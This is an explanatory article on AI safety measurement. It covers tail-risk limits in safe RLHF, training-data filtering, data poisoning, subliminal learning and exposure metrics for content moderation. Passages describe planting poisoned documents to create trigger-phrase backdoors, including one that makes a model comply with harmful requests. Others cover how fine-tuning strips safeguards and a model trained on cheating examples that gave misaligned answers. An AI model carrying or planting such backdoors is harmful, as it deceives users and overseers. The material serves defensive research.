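Another approach compares the full distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. The trained model is safer, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, if its cost is no higher than the reference model's at any percentile. A model fails this test if training makes its typical responses safer but its worst ones less safe than the reference model's.

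*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called RAD. Perfect dominance is hard to train for, so RAD adds up the improvements across percentiles and requires the total to reach a threshold, which was 10 in the paper's experiments. Developers can give some percentiles more weight, and counting only the worst responses makes RAD target CVaR.

The total leaves out any percentile at which the trained model is worse. Suppose training lowers the cost of 90% of responses by 12 and raises the cost of the worst 10% by 100. With equal weights, RAD counts an improvement of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the threshold. The average cost has fallen by only 0.8, so a limit that required the average to fall by 10 would have rejected this model. RAD would also have rejected it if all the weight were on the worst responses. The guarantee holds only if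 such deteriorations disappear, and Chittepu and colleagues say they typically approach zero late in training.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several weightings and compared it with Safe RLHF. The share of safe responses was measured with the same cost model used in training. On HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts that none of the models had trained on, GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of responses and picked the less harmful one. Comparisons without a winner counted as ties.

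| Method | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Equal weights brought no clear benefit over an average limit, so the gains seem to come from emphasizing high-cost responses. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but lower costs in the tail, as a tail limit should. It was also less helpful according to the reward model, while the exponential version was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The HarmBench differences are modest, and because they measure how often one response was less harmful than another, they don't show how often a model did something severe.

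### Being confident about the average

A developer can only estimate a model's average cost from a sample, so a model that exceeds the limit may pass by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF, which adds a safety margin to the estimated average cost during training. It then tests the model on prompts kept out of training and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no model.

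In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the safety limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would get through all 30 trials without a failure only about 4% of the time. In single runs at five increasingly strict limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response as less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29.

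The guarantee covers the average cost, not the worst responses. A model like Liu, Zheng and Sun's, with an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70, would have a 90% upper confidence bound of about −0.24 on its average cost after 4,000 test responses. It would pass a limit of zero even if nearly half of its responses were unsafe. More test data would make the developer more certain of the average without making any response safer. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set contains. Chittepu and colleagues warn that it can weaken if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection.

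### The data that tail limits need

Limits on the worst cases use data inefficiently. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on human feedback to maximize the average reward over only the worst fraction of responses. The simplest way to do this, according to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), is to generate responses normally and discard all but the worst. If the fraction is 1%, training discards 99 of every 100 responses. The 2025 paper's method instead generates low-reward responses more often, so that training includes more examples of rare failures.

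Evaluation has the same problem. Each of Tetteh and Fleming's worst-tenth figures averages only ten episodes out of 100, so a disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes would be missing from about 90% of such evaluations. A developer would need 10,000 episodes to get ten from the worst 0.1%.

Averaging over a larger fraction of the worst responses requires less data but can hide rare harms, as a small KL divergence can. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a cost of 1,000 and all the others cost nothing. The CVaR at 10% is only 1, because the worst tenth consists almost entirely of harmless responses. A developer who wants to limit this harm has to choose a fraction close to one in 10,000 and needs enough data to estimate the CVaR at that fraction.

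### Errors in the cost score

The simulator counts violations exactly in the navigation tasks, but for language models another model estimates the cost. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, classified 85.8% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Human annotators agreed with one another about safety only 66.5% of the time. The cost scores also apply to single responses, so they can miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

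Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words even when the response is harmless. For example, the model gave an unsafe score to a response that refused to help someone get into government databases and warned that social engineering is "dangerous and unethical".

Pandit and colleagues blame part of the problem on learning from comparisons. When two responses are both safe, the cost model has to give one of them a higher cost, which can push that cost above zero. They argue that comparisons outnumber safety labels as the number of responses grows. For example, five responses give ten comparisons but only five labels. This argument is weaker for Dai and colleagues' training method, which uses both responses' safety labels in every comparison, and stronger for HC-RLHF, which leaves the labels out. HC-RLHF's costs,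 like a reward model's scores, are meaningful only relative to one another, so a limit of zero has no fixed meaning.

Pandit and colleagues instead train a classifier on safety labels to output scores between 0 and 1. They report about 92% agreement with human judgments. This range also prevents the worst compensation, because no response can have a negative cost. If the average score is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of responses can score 0.5 or higher.

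Pandit and colleagues' penalty still acts on the average. It averages the costs and then replaces a negative result with zero, while RePO replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. With Peng and colleagues' costs of −10 and +5, their formula would give a penalty of zero and RePO's a penalty of 2.5. Pandit and colleagues chose the average because they expect a limit on every response to make training brittle.

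Errors in the score can matter more under a tail limit than under an average one. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are harmful and the cost model is right 86% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses. It flags 0.86% of all responses correctly and 13.9% by mistake, so about 94% of the flagged responses are harmless. A limit on the highest-scoring tenth of responses would mostly discourage harmless answers that contain alarming words, and it would not apply to harmful responses with low scores.

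## Training-data filters and what the model learns

A cost model scores what a language model writes, but developers also use classifiers much earlier, to decide which text the model will learn from. In a training-data filter, the classifier scores every document for harmful content, and the developer removes documents that score above a threshold. The limited quantity is the score of each remaining document, or sometimes the share of harmful documents in the collection, while the target quantity is what the model can do after training on the filtered collection.

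Filtering training data can work very well at keeping a model from learning a whole subject. It protects less against behavior that a model can pick up from a few hundred documents, or from text with nothing visibly wrong in it.

### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that really are harmful. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, so developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1, a score that combines the two:

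F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a collection of a billion documents includes a million harmful ones. A filter removes 990,000 of them and, by mistake, 10 million harmless documents. Its recall is 99%, so 10,000 harmful documents remain, but its precision is only 9% (990,000/10,990,000) and its F1 is 0.17.

If the developer collects ten times as much text of the same kind, the filter leaves 100,000 harmful documents instead of 10,000. Recall, precision and F1 stay the same, and so does the share of harmful documents in the remaining text, about one in 100,000. The developer can't tell from any of these numbers whether 10,000 or 100,000 harmful documents are enough to teach the model the harmful skill.

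When precision and recall are both high, missing one harmful document also lowers F1 about as much as removing one harmless document by mistake. But a developer worried about weapons would gladly lose many harmless documents to catch one more harmful one.

### Filtering out medicine

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how filters affect the trained model. Their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, increasing the amount of text in proportion to model size.

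Rathi and Radford tested one filter that removed whole documents and another that replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder. For each filter, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on held-out text. The table gives the results for the largest models.

| Filter | F1 of the classifier on test text | Compute slowdown in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 0.94 | About 30 times |
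| Single tokens | 0.89 | Over 7,000 times |

A slowdown of 30 means that a model trained on unfiltered text needs a thirtieth of the compute to predict medical text equally well. When training data grow in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size. At predicting medical text, the document-filtered model therefore roughly matched an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model roughly matched one with 22 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the token filter's slowdown of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation, but the gap between the two filters is far too large to be an artifact of extrapolation.

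The document classifier had the higher F1, but its filter was much weaker. The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable, since one is computed over documents and the other over tokens. A document classifier may correctly label a travel article as non-medical even though one paragraph explains how to treat malaria, and the model will still learn from that paragraph. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from short passages in English documents.

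The token-filtered models also did badly on medical questions. They scored near chance on two sets of exam questions, and their free-form answers to common health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably.

Both filters had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging. But the slowdown is a ratio between a filtered model and an unfiltered one, and the filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly. The threshold kept medical ability far below what it would otherwise have been but set no upper limit on it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get past the filter.

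### Moving the threshold

Token filtering's advantage over document filtering didn't depend on one choice of threshold. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at a range of thresholds, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and found that token filtering could match document filtering's effect on medicine while doing less damage to biology.

Rathi and Radford then trained models of several sizes at different token thresholds. Stricter thresholds weakened medical ability further and also made the models worse at everything else. As the models grew, however, strict filtering came closer to the best available trade-off between weak medical ability and strong general ability. Their explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but only most of the text worth keeping, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what is left. A developer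 with plenty of compute can therefore use a much lower threshold than the one that maximizes F1.

This matters most when the classifier is poor. Rathi and Radford simulated worse classifiers by randomly flipping some of the labels. A small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects. Even their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A stricter threshold can recover some of the lost effectiveness, but it also removes more useful text.

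Even with perfect labels, the quantity the filter limits would differ from the one it is meant to limit. The classifier identifies medical knowledge, but Rathi and Radford want to remove any text that improves medical ability, and some of that text does not look medical. They therefore call the label a proxy. They suggest that developers could instead estimate how much each piece of text contributes to a capability and filter on that.

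### Knowledge related to biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested document filtering on larger, 6.9-billion-parameter models. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. They filtered out text on biology topics used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, and trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a separate collection with more instructional and specialist text.

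O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main collection and 9.36% in the final one. The weak filter did the same in the main collection. In the final collection, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier and removed only those the classifier also judged relevant, which was 4.96% of documents. The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. Because the classifier in the two-stage pipeline read only flagged documents, filtering used less than 1% of the compute for training.

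The standard test, WMDP-Bio, has four options per question, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version that scores each answer separately, so a model can't compare the options. The filtered models performed at about chance on this version, and their general knowledge didn't suffer.

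The filtered models were also hard to retrain on the kind of text the filter had removed. They resisted relearning it better than models with other safeguards, even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of it over about 10,000 steps. Attackers can consistently undo safeguards from earlier work, which developers add after pretraining, within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. It lost its effect even when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which didn't change the filtered models' scores.

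A 10,000-step attack is long by research standards, but this one took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The filter had limited what the models learned in training, but not their ability to use a document they were given.

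The result matters most for agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that the extra danger may be small, because anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search the web themselves. That argument is weaker if the person couldn't understand the papers without the model's help. Adding circuit breaking to the filter stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no defense or combination of defenses held up when the models were retrained and then given the abstract along with the questions.

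This limitation can be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. The company could train a model on filtered data and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

### When a threshold controls a capability

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which, after safety training, models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. They suggest this is because filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. Scientific facts are precise, and a model can learn them only from the small set of documents that contain them. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request doesn't require any particular fact, so a model can do either without having been trained on an example.

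The results for medicine and biology fit the hypothesis that a filter threshold is most likely to control a capability when the capability depends on many specific facts, a classifier can recognize the text that contains them, and the text the classifier misses is too little to learn from. Developers can check only the first two conditions before training. The third depends on the model, so they have to test the trained model.

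Filtering can also affect how a model responds to questions about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model succeeded because it only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text.

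### Adding suppression to the filter

A filter removes documents about an unwanted subject, but the model may still learn the subject from the documents that remain. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore describes data selection as a proxy for what the final model learns. Its method filters the data and also pushes the model away from the subject throughout pretraining.

Glarou and Jaggi also chose medicine as the subject to remove. They ranked the documents with a classifier and removed the most medical ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. They then trained the model on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step in the opposite direction, called gradient ascent, to make the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. Gradient ascent is known to damage a model's general abilities when developers apply it after training.

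They measured resistance by retraining each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. RMU is an unlearning method they applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
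| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required 20 times as much retraining as document filtering and nine times as much as token filtering. It did somewhat more damage to biology than document filtering, but less than token filtering.

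Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model saw in pretraining. The measure also has a weakness, since a model may get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style. Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining well past this point and also tested the models on medical questions. By the end, DETER was still ahead of document filtering but no better than token filtering. Its advantage over token filtering therefore seems to be that relearning takes longer, at least on these tests. Glarou and Jaggi did not combine DETER with token filtering, which might work better than either alone.

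### The number or the share of bad documents

A model needs a great deal of text to learn medicine but very little to learn some narrow behaviors. An attacker may plant documents on the web in the hope that a developer will train on them. Researchers call this data poisoning. One common aim is to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase.

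Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, which would make attacks harder as datasets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as is usual for the smallest. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

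Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data produced a working backdoor at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of poisoned documents predicted whether the attack succeeded, rather than their share of the data.

Limiting such documents to 0.001% of the training tokens would protect the 600-million-parameter model from the backdoor, but not the 13-billion-parameter model. The limit would permit about 70 documents for the smaller model, fewer than the 100 that failed, and about 1,550 for the larger one, six times as many as the backdoor needed.

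Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on whether this backdoor worked.

Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors. More complex behaviors may take more examples to learn. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors learned in pretraining survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one kind of backdoor they studied.

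The share of training data that is corrupted does matter for a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the training tokens and compared each model with a clean one of the same design. The damage to the model's predictions on clean text rose roughly as a power of the corrupted share, though the exponent changed with model size and training time. Narrow behaviors set off by a trigger phrase tend to depend on the number of poisoned documents instead. A plausible reason is that clean text constantly corrects general errors but almost never contains the trigger phrase. There are exceptions, since *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a fine-tuning attack whose success tracked the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

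### When clean data make things worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases where adding clean data to a fixed set of bad examples strengthened their effect, when it should have weakened that effect or left it unchanged.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which each request began with the name Michael and asked for a bird species, and each answer gave a name not used since the 19th century. Earlier research had shown that training on such answers could make a model adopt a 19th-century persona on unrelated topics. Models trained on only these examples adopted this persona in at most 10% of responses to prompts containing "Michael". When the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users' names, the rate rose to 72% in one model and 77% in another. It stayed low for prompts with other names.

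Their explanation is that when every example contains both a bird question and the name Michael, the model can't learn which of them goes with the old-fashioned answers. In the clean examples, bird questions often have modern answers, so the model links the old-fashioned persona to the name.

Both cases had the same number of bad examples, so a limit on that number would have missed the change. A limit on their share would also have failed, because adding clean data lowered the share while the effect grew. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 5,000 examples, the persona was most common at intermediate shares and rare when the data were all clean or all bad.

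The effect also occurred with a harmful behavior. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, with instructions that explicitly asked for cheating, and then tested it on unrelated questions under the same instructions. It gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. A developer who tests a suspicious set of documents by training a model on them alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the documents are harmless.

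### Traits with no visible trace

All these filters assume that harmful text looks different from harmless text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can acquire a trait from text that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes and extends the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers and separators. A student model, usually a copy of the same original model, trains on the lists without seeing the instruction. When asked about its favorite animal, the student may then answer "cat" far more often than before.

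The filter makes no mistakes in this experiment. Every remaining document is a list of numbers, and even a perfect classifier for text about cats would give each one a score of zero, so lowering the threshold can't help. The preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses, and learning to imitate those choices moves the student's weights toward the teacher's in other ways too.

The effect also occurs in data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through data for eight new tasks, even after a rule-based filter and a language model had removed references to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that preferences passed through faithful paraphrases despite aggressive filtering, although only two of five traits passed strongly and the experiments used one small model.

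Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile. Most experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. They found that the effect was strongest when the additional set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one setup, training raised the share of responses that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% under the prompt used in training, but to only 12.9% when they removed that prompt.

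This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but developers can't ignore it because LoRA is common in practice. The effect also depends on the prompt, so a developer who tests the student under different instructions might miss it. Clean data can bring out a hidden trait here too. Clarke and colleagues trained a student on 5,000 number lists from a teacher instructed to answer in German, and the student never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary number lists, 72% of its responses to prompts containing the trigger name were in German.

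### Limiting the student instead of the data

If the text shows no visible sign of the trait, a developer can limit how the student changes. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) add a KL penalty that keeps the student close to the original model early in training. The penalty stays at full strength for the first pass through the data, then falls steadily to zero.

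They tested this on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Teacher models that favored one animal generated either number lists or worked solutions to school math problems, and a filter removed any mention of the animal. The table gives average changes from the original models in percentage points. The trait measure is the probability of naming the animal, averaged over training.

| Training | Trait, number lists | Trait, mathematics | Mathematics accuracy |
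|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with no preference | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Teacher with a preference | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Teacher with a preference, early KL penalty | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

The penalty removed most of the unwanted change and little of the useful learning, but results varied between models. For Gemma-3-4B, it cut the increase in the trait from 13.3 points to 4.1, which is still substantial, and Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of mathematics accuracy. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some layers gave less consistent results.

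A penalty applied only late in training, or one that grew stronger over time, gave a worse trade-off than a constant one. Yanagisawa and colleagues also found that the trait sometimes rose and then fell during training, so testing only the finished model could miss it.

The penalty applied to number lists and mathematics solutions, but it reduced changes in how the student answered questions about animals. This experimental result may not hold for other traits. Most of the tests concerned animal preferences, one concerned answering in French, and none concerned a dangerous behavior.

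Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) tested a harmful trait in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They identify a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait and limit how far the student moves along it. This reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. The limit is closer to the target quantity than a general KL penalty is, but the developer has to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* aims to remove that requirement by discovering hidden traits without a description of them. The paper reports that its method can identify and prevent the transfer without harming performance on the intended task, though it needs trait-carrying datasets from several different tasks.

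## Output filters and what people are exposed to

A model trained on carefully filtered text can still write something harmful, so developers often run another classifier on its outputs before anyone sees them. Social media platforms run similar classifiers on what their users post. The filter blocks any item that scores above a threshold, so it limits the score of each item. Its purpose is to limit exposure, or how much harmful material reaches people. Exposure can grow even if the filter blocks every item above the threshold, because it also depends on how many people see the items that pass and how much each person sees over time.

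### From recall to exposure

Suppose a chatbot produces 100 million outputs a day and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, are harmful. A filter with a recall of 95% blocks 95,000 of these and lets 5,000 through. As with training data, the number that gets through grows with volume, so 10,000 would get through if traffic doubled. At the original volume, the developer would need a recall of 99.5% to reduce the number from 5,000 to 500.

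If the filter also blocks one in every 1,000 harmless outputs, it blocks 99,900 of them a day, slightly more than the number of harmful outputs it catches.

A chatbot's output usually has one reader, but a video can have millions of viewers. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* covers a quarter in which YouTube removed 9,456,987 videos for breaking its rules. It groups them by how many views they had before removal. The last column of the table shows the implied total views for each group.

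| Views before removal | Share of removed videos | Implied total views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.88% | 0 |
| 1–10 | 25.33% | 2.4–24 million |
| 11–100 | 9.47% | 10–90 million |
| 101–1,000 | 6.47% | 62–612 million |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2.58% | 0.24–2.4 billion |
| Over 10,000 | 1.27% | Over 1.2 billion |

Four-fifths of the removed videos had ten views or fewer each, and at most 24 million views combined. The 1.27% in the last row had over 1.2 billion views, at least 50 times as many. A filter that caught all the other removed videos before anyone saw them would have had 98.7% recall on this set, but people would still have watched the videos in the last row over 1.2 billion times.

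### YouTube's violative view rate

In 2021, YouTube began publishing an estimate of exposure called the violative view rate. Google's *Transparency Report* defines it as the proportion of views in a given quarter that go to videos that violate YouTube's guidelines, excluding spam. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* compares a video that stays up for more than 24 hours but gets 100 views with one that gets thousands of views within a few hours. The second video reaches far more people, even though the first looks worse when measured by removal time.

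Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes how YouTube calculates the rate:

1. A classifier gives each video a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the chance of a violation.
2. YouTube divides views into five groups, four by score and one for videos that have no score yet.
3. Each day it draws thousands of views at random from these groups, so a widely watched video is more likely to enter the sample.
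4. Trained reviewers decide whether each sampled video breaks the rules.
5. YouTube averages the results, weighting each group by its share of all views.

YouTube adjusts the size of each group's sample daily, using results from the previous 90 days, to make the estimate as precise as possible. Barnett illustrates this with an invented population in which 0.2% of views are violations. The lowest-risk group has 80% of the views but gets 52% of a sample of 4,000, while the highest-risk group has 1% of the views and gets 6% of the sample. The estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size.

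In Barnett's example, a fifth of all violating views come from the lowest-risk group. A filter based on the same score would miss them at any practical threshold. The platform can count them only because people also review views that the classifier scores as low-risk. If a company estimated exposure from its filter's own scores, the estimate would leave out the violating views the filter missed.

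The violative view rate fell from between 0.63% and 0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.18% (plus or minus 0.01 percentage points) in the first quarter of 2021. That margin covers only sampling error. If reviewers missed a third of the violations in the sample, the true rate would be 0.27%. Google commissioned and paid for Barnett's review, which endorses the sampling method but doesn't evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

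A percentage also leaves the total unknown. The NZ Herald reported in 2021 that YouTube would not disclose how many times people had watched the offending videos. At 0.18%, every billion views include 1.8 million views of violating videos. If total viewing doubles and the rate stays the same, exposure also doubles.

The rate also depends on YouTube's rules. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling raised it slightly in early 2025. A looser rule would lower the rate without changing what anyone watches.

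### Meta's prevalence

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a similar estimate called prevalence. It is the share of content views that go to violating content, and Meta estimates it separately for each kind of violation by having a sample labeled. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes prevalence as steady in most areas during the first half of 2026 and gives these exceptions:

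| Content | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta attributes the first change to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and the other two to real-world events. Exposure to violent content on Instagram therefore rose by about half for a reason unrelated to the filter's accuracy.

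Some changes in reported prevalence come from changes in how it is measured. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* explains that nudity on Instagram appeared to increase because Meta had become better at measuring it, while actual views had not risen. Prevalence rose in several areas the next quarter, which *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes largely to changes in how Meta trained reviewers and organized their work. To compare two quarters properly, a company would have to relabel some of the older sample under the newer standards.

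Bullying is especially hard to measure this way because a reviewer who sees one sampled comment may not know whether two friends are joking or one person has been tormenting the other for months. Davis and Bhattacharyya (2021) warned that "context is critical" when they introduced Meta's first prevalence figures for bullying in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*.

### Who sees the harmful content

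An overall rate of harmful views can hide heavy exposure among a few users. If all users are equally active, a rate of 0.1% could mean that everyone sees harmful content in one view out of 1,000, or that 1% of users see it in one view out of ten and the rest never see it.

Even if the violation rate were the same for everyone, heavy users would see more violations. At 0.2%, someone who views 100 posts a day sees one violation every five days, while someone who views 2,000 sees four a day. According to an internal Instagram document released in US litigation and cited in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026), 0.1% of the people who use Instagram on a given day spend more than 6.83 hours on it.

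Exposure can also rise sharply for a small group without much effect on a platform's average. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a count of abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers. After Meta scaled back its proactive enforcement, threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and targeted expressions of hate from 6,900 to more than 30,000. The comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a more heated political climate. Still, increases of this size would barely change a platform-wide rate.

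Exposure to harmful content may also vary with age. In a trial that MLex (2026) covered, lawyers for 29 states suing Meta alleged that internal documents showed teenagers were more likely than adults to see harmful content on Instagram. In his testimony, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended the company's openness with users. Separate prevalence figures for teenagers and adults would help outsiders judge the allegation.

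A view rate also counts only what breaks the platform's rules, as the platform's reviewers interpret them. Global Disinformation Index's *Monetising Hate* (2026) analyzed 100 English-language YouTube channels that publish what the organization classifies as hate speech. It examined two in detail and found videos that may break YouTube's rules but were still online and showing ads in September 2026. The channels were not a random sample, so the analysis can't show that YouTube's estimate is too low. But if YouTube's reviewers consider such videos acceptable, its violative view rate won't count them, however many people watch.

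Surveys can capture some of what the rules leave out. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that Béjar, who used to work at Meta, described internal studies that asked users, including teenagers, about harmful content they had encountered and how it made them feel. Answers depend on memory and on what each person considers harmful, so a survey works better alongside prevalence than as a replacement for it.

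Critics also object that companies publish too little to show whether their safeguards work. Facebook removed 4.6 million pieces of content under its child sexual exploitation policy in the first quarter of 2025. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that nobody can tell whether this is a lot without knowing how common the content is and what effect its removal had. Chapman and Steinberg (2026) report in *Measuring Risk II* that Snap, which runs Snapchat, estimates violations from a random sample of public posts. But Snap redacted its figures for self-harm and dangerous activities from its public risk assessment in the European Union.

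Chapman and Steinberg's broader criticism is that the assessments concentrate on harmful content and neglect product design. Snap's assessment doesn't analyze Streaks, a count of the consecutive days on which two users have sent each other pictures, although an internal document described the result as "a compulsive behavioral pattern". This pattern can develop without any picture breaking a rule, so even perfect prevalence data wouldn't reveal it.

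### Failures over a long conversation

Reach matters less for a private chatbot conversation, but one person may receive hundreds of replies. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and passing the filter. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 replies is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Failures within a conversation are not independent, because the replies share a user, a topic and much of the preceding text. For a given average failure rate, this clustering lowers the share of conversations that contain any failures. If 0.1% of replies fail, conversations of 200 replies average 0.2 failures each. About 18% of these conversations would contain a failure if failures were independent, but only 2% would if failures came in groups of ten.

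Differences between users have a similar effect. If 1% of users had a failure rate of 10% and everyone else had no failures, the average would still be 0.1%, but only about 1% of conversations would include a failure. Each of those users would receive about 20 harmful replies. Dependence between failures can't raise the 18% above 20%, because the share of conversations with at least one failure can't exceed the average number of failures per conversation, which is 0.2.

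The larger danger is that 0.1% is the wrong average. A developer who measures the failure rate on short exchanges will underestimate the risk if failures become more common as a conversation goes on. With a rate of 0.1% for the first 50 replies and 1% for the next 150, the chance of at least one failure rises to 79%, even if failures are otherwise independent.

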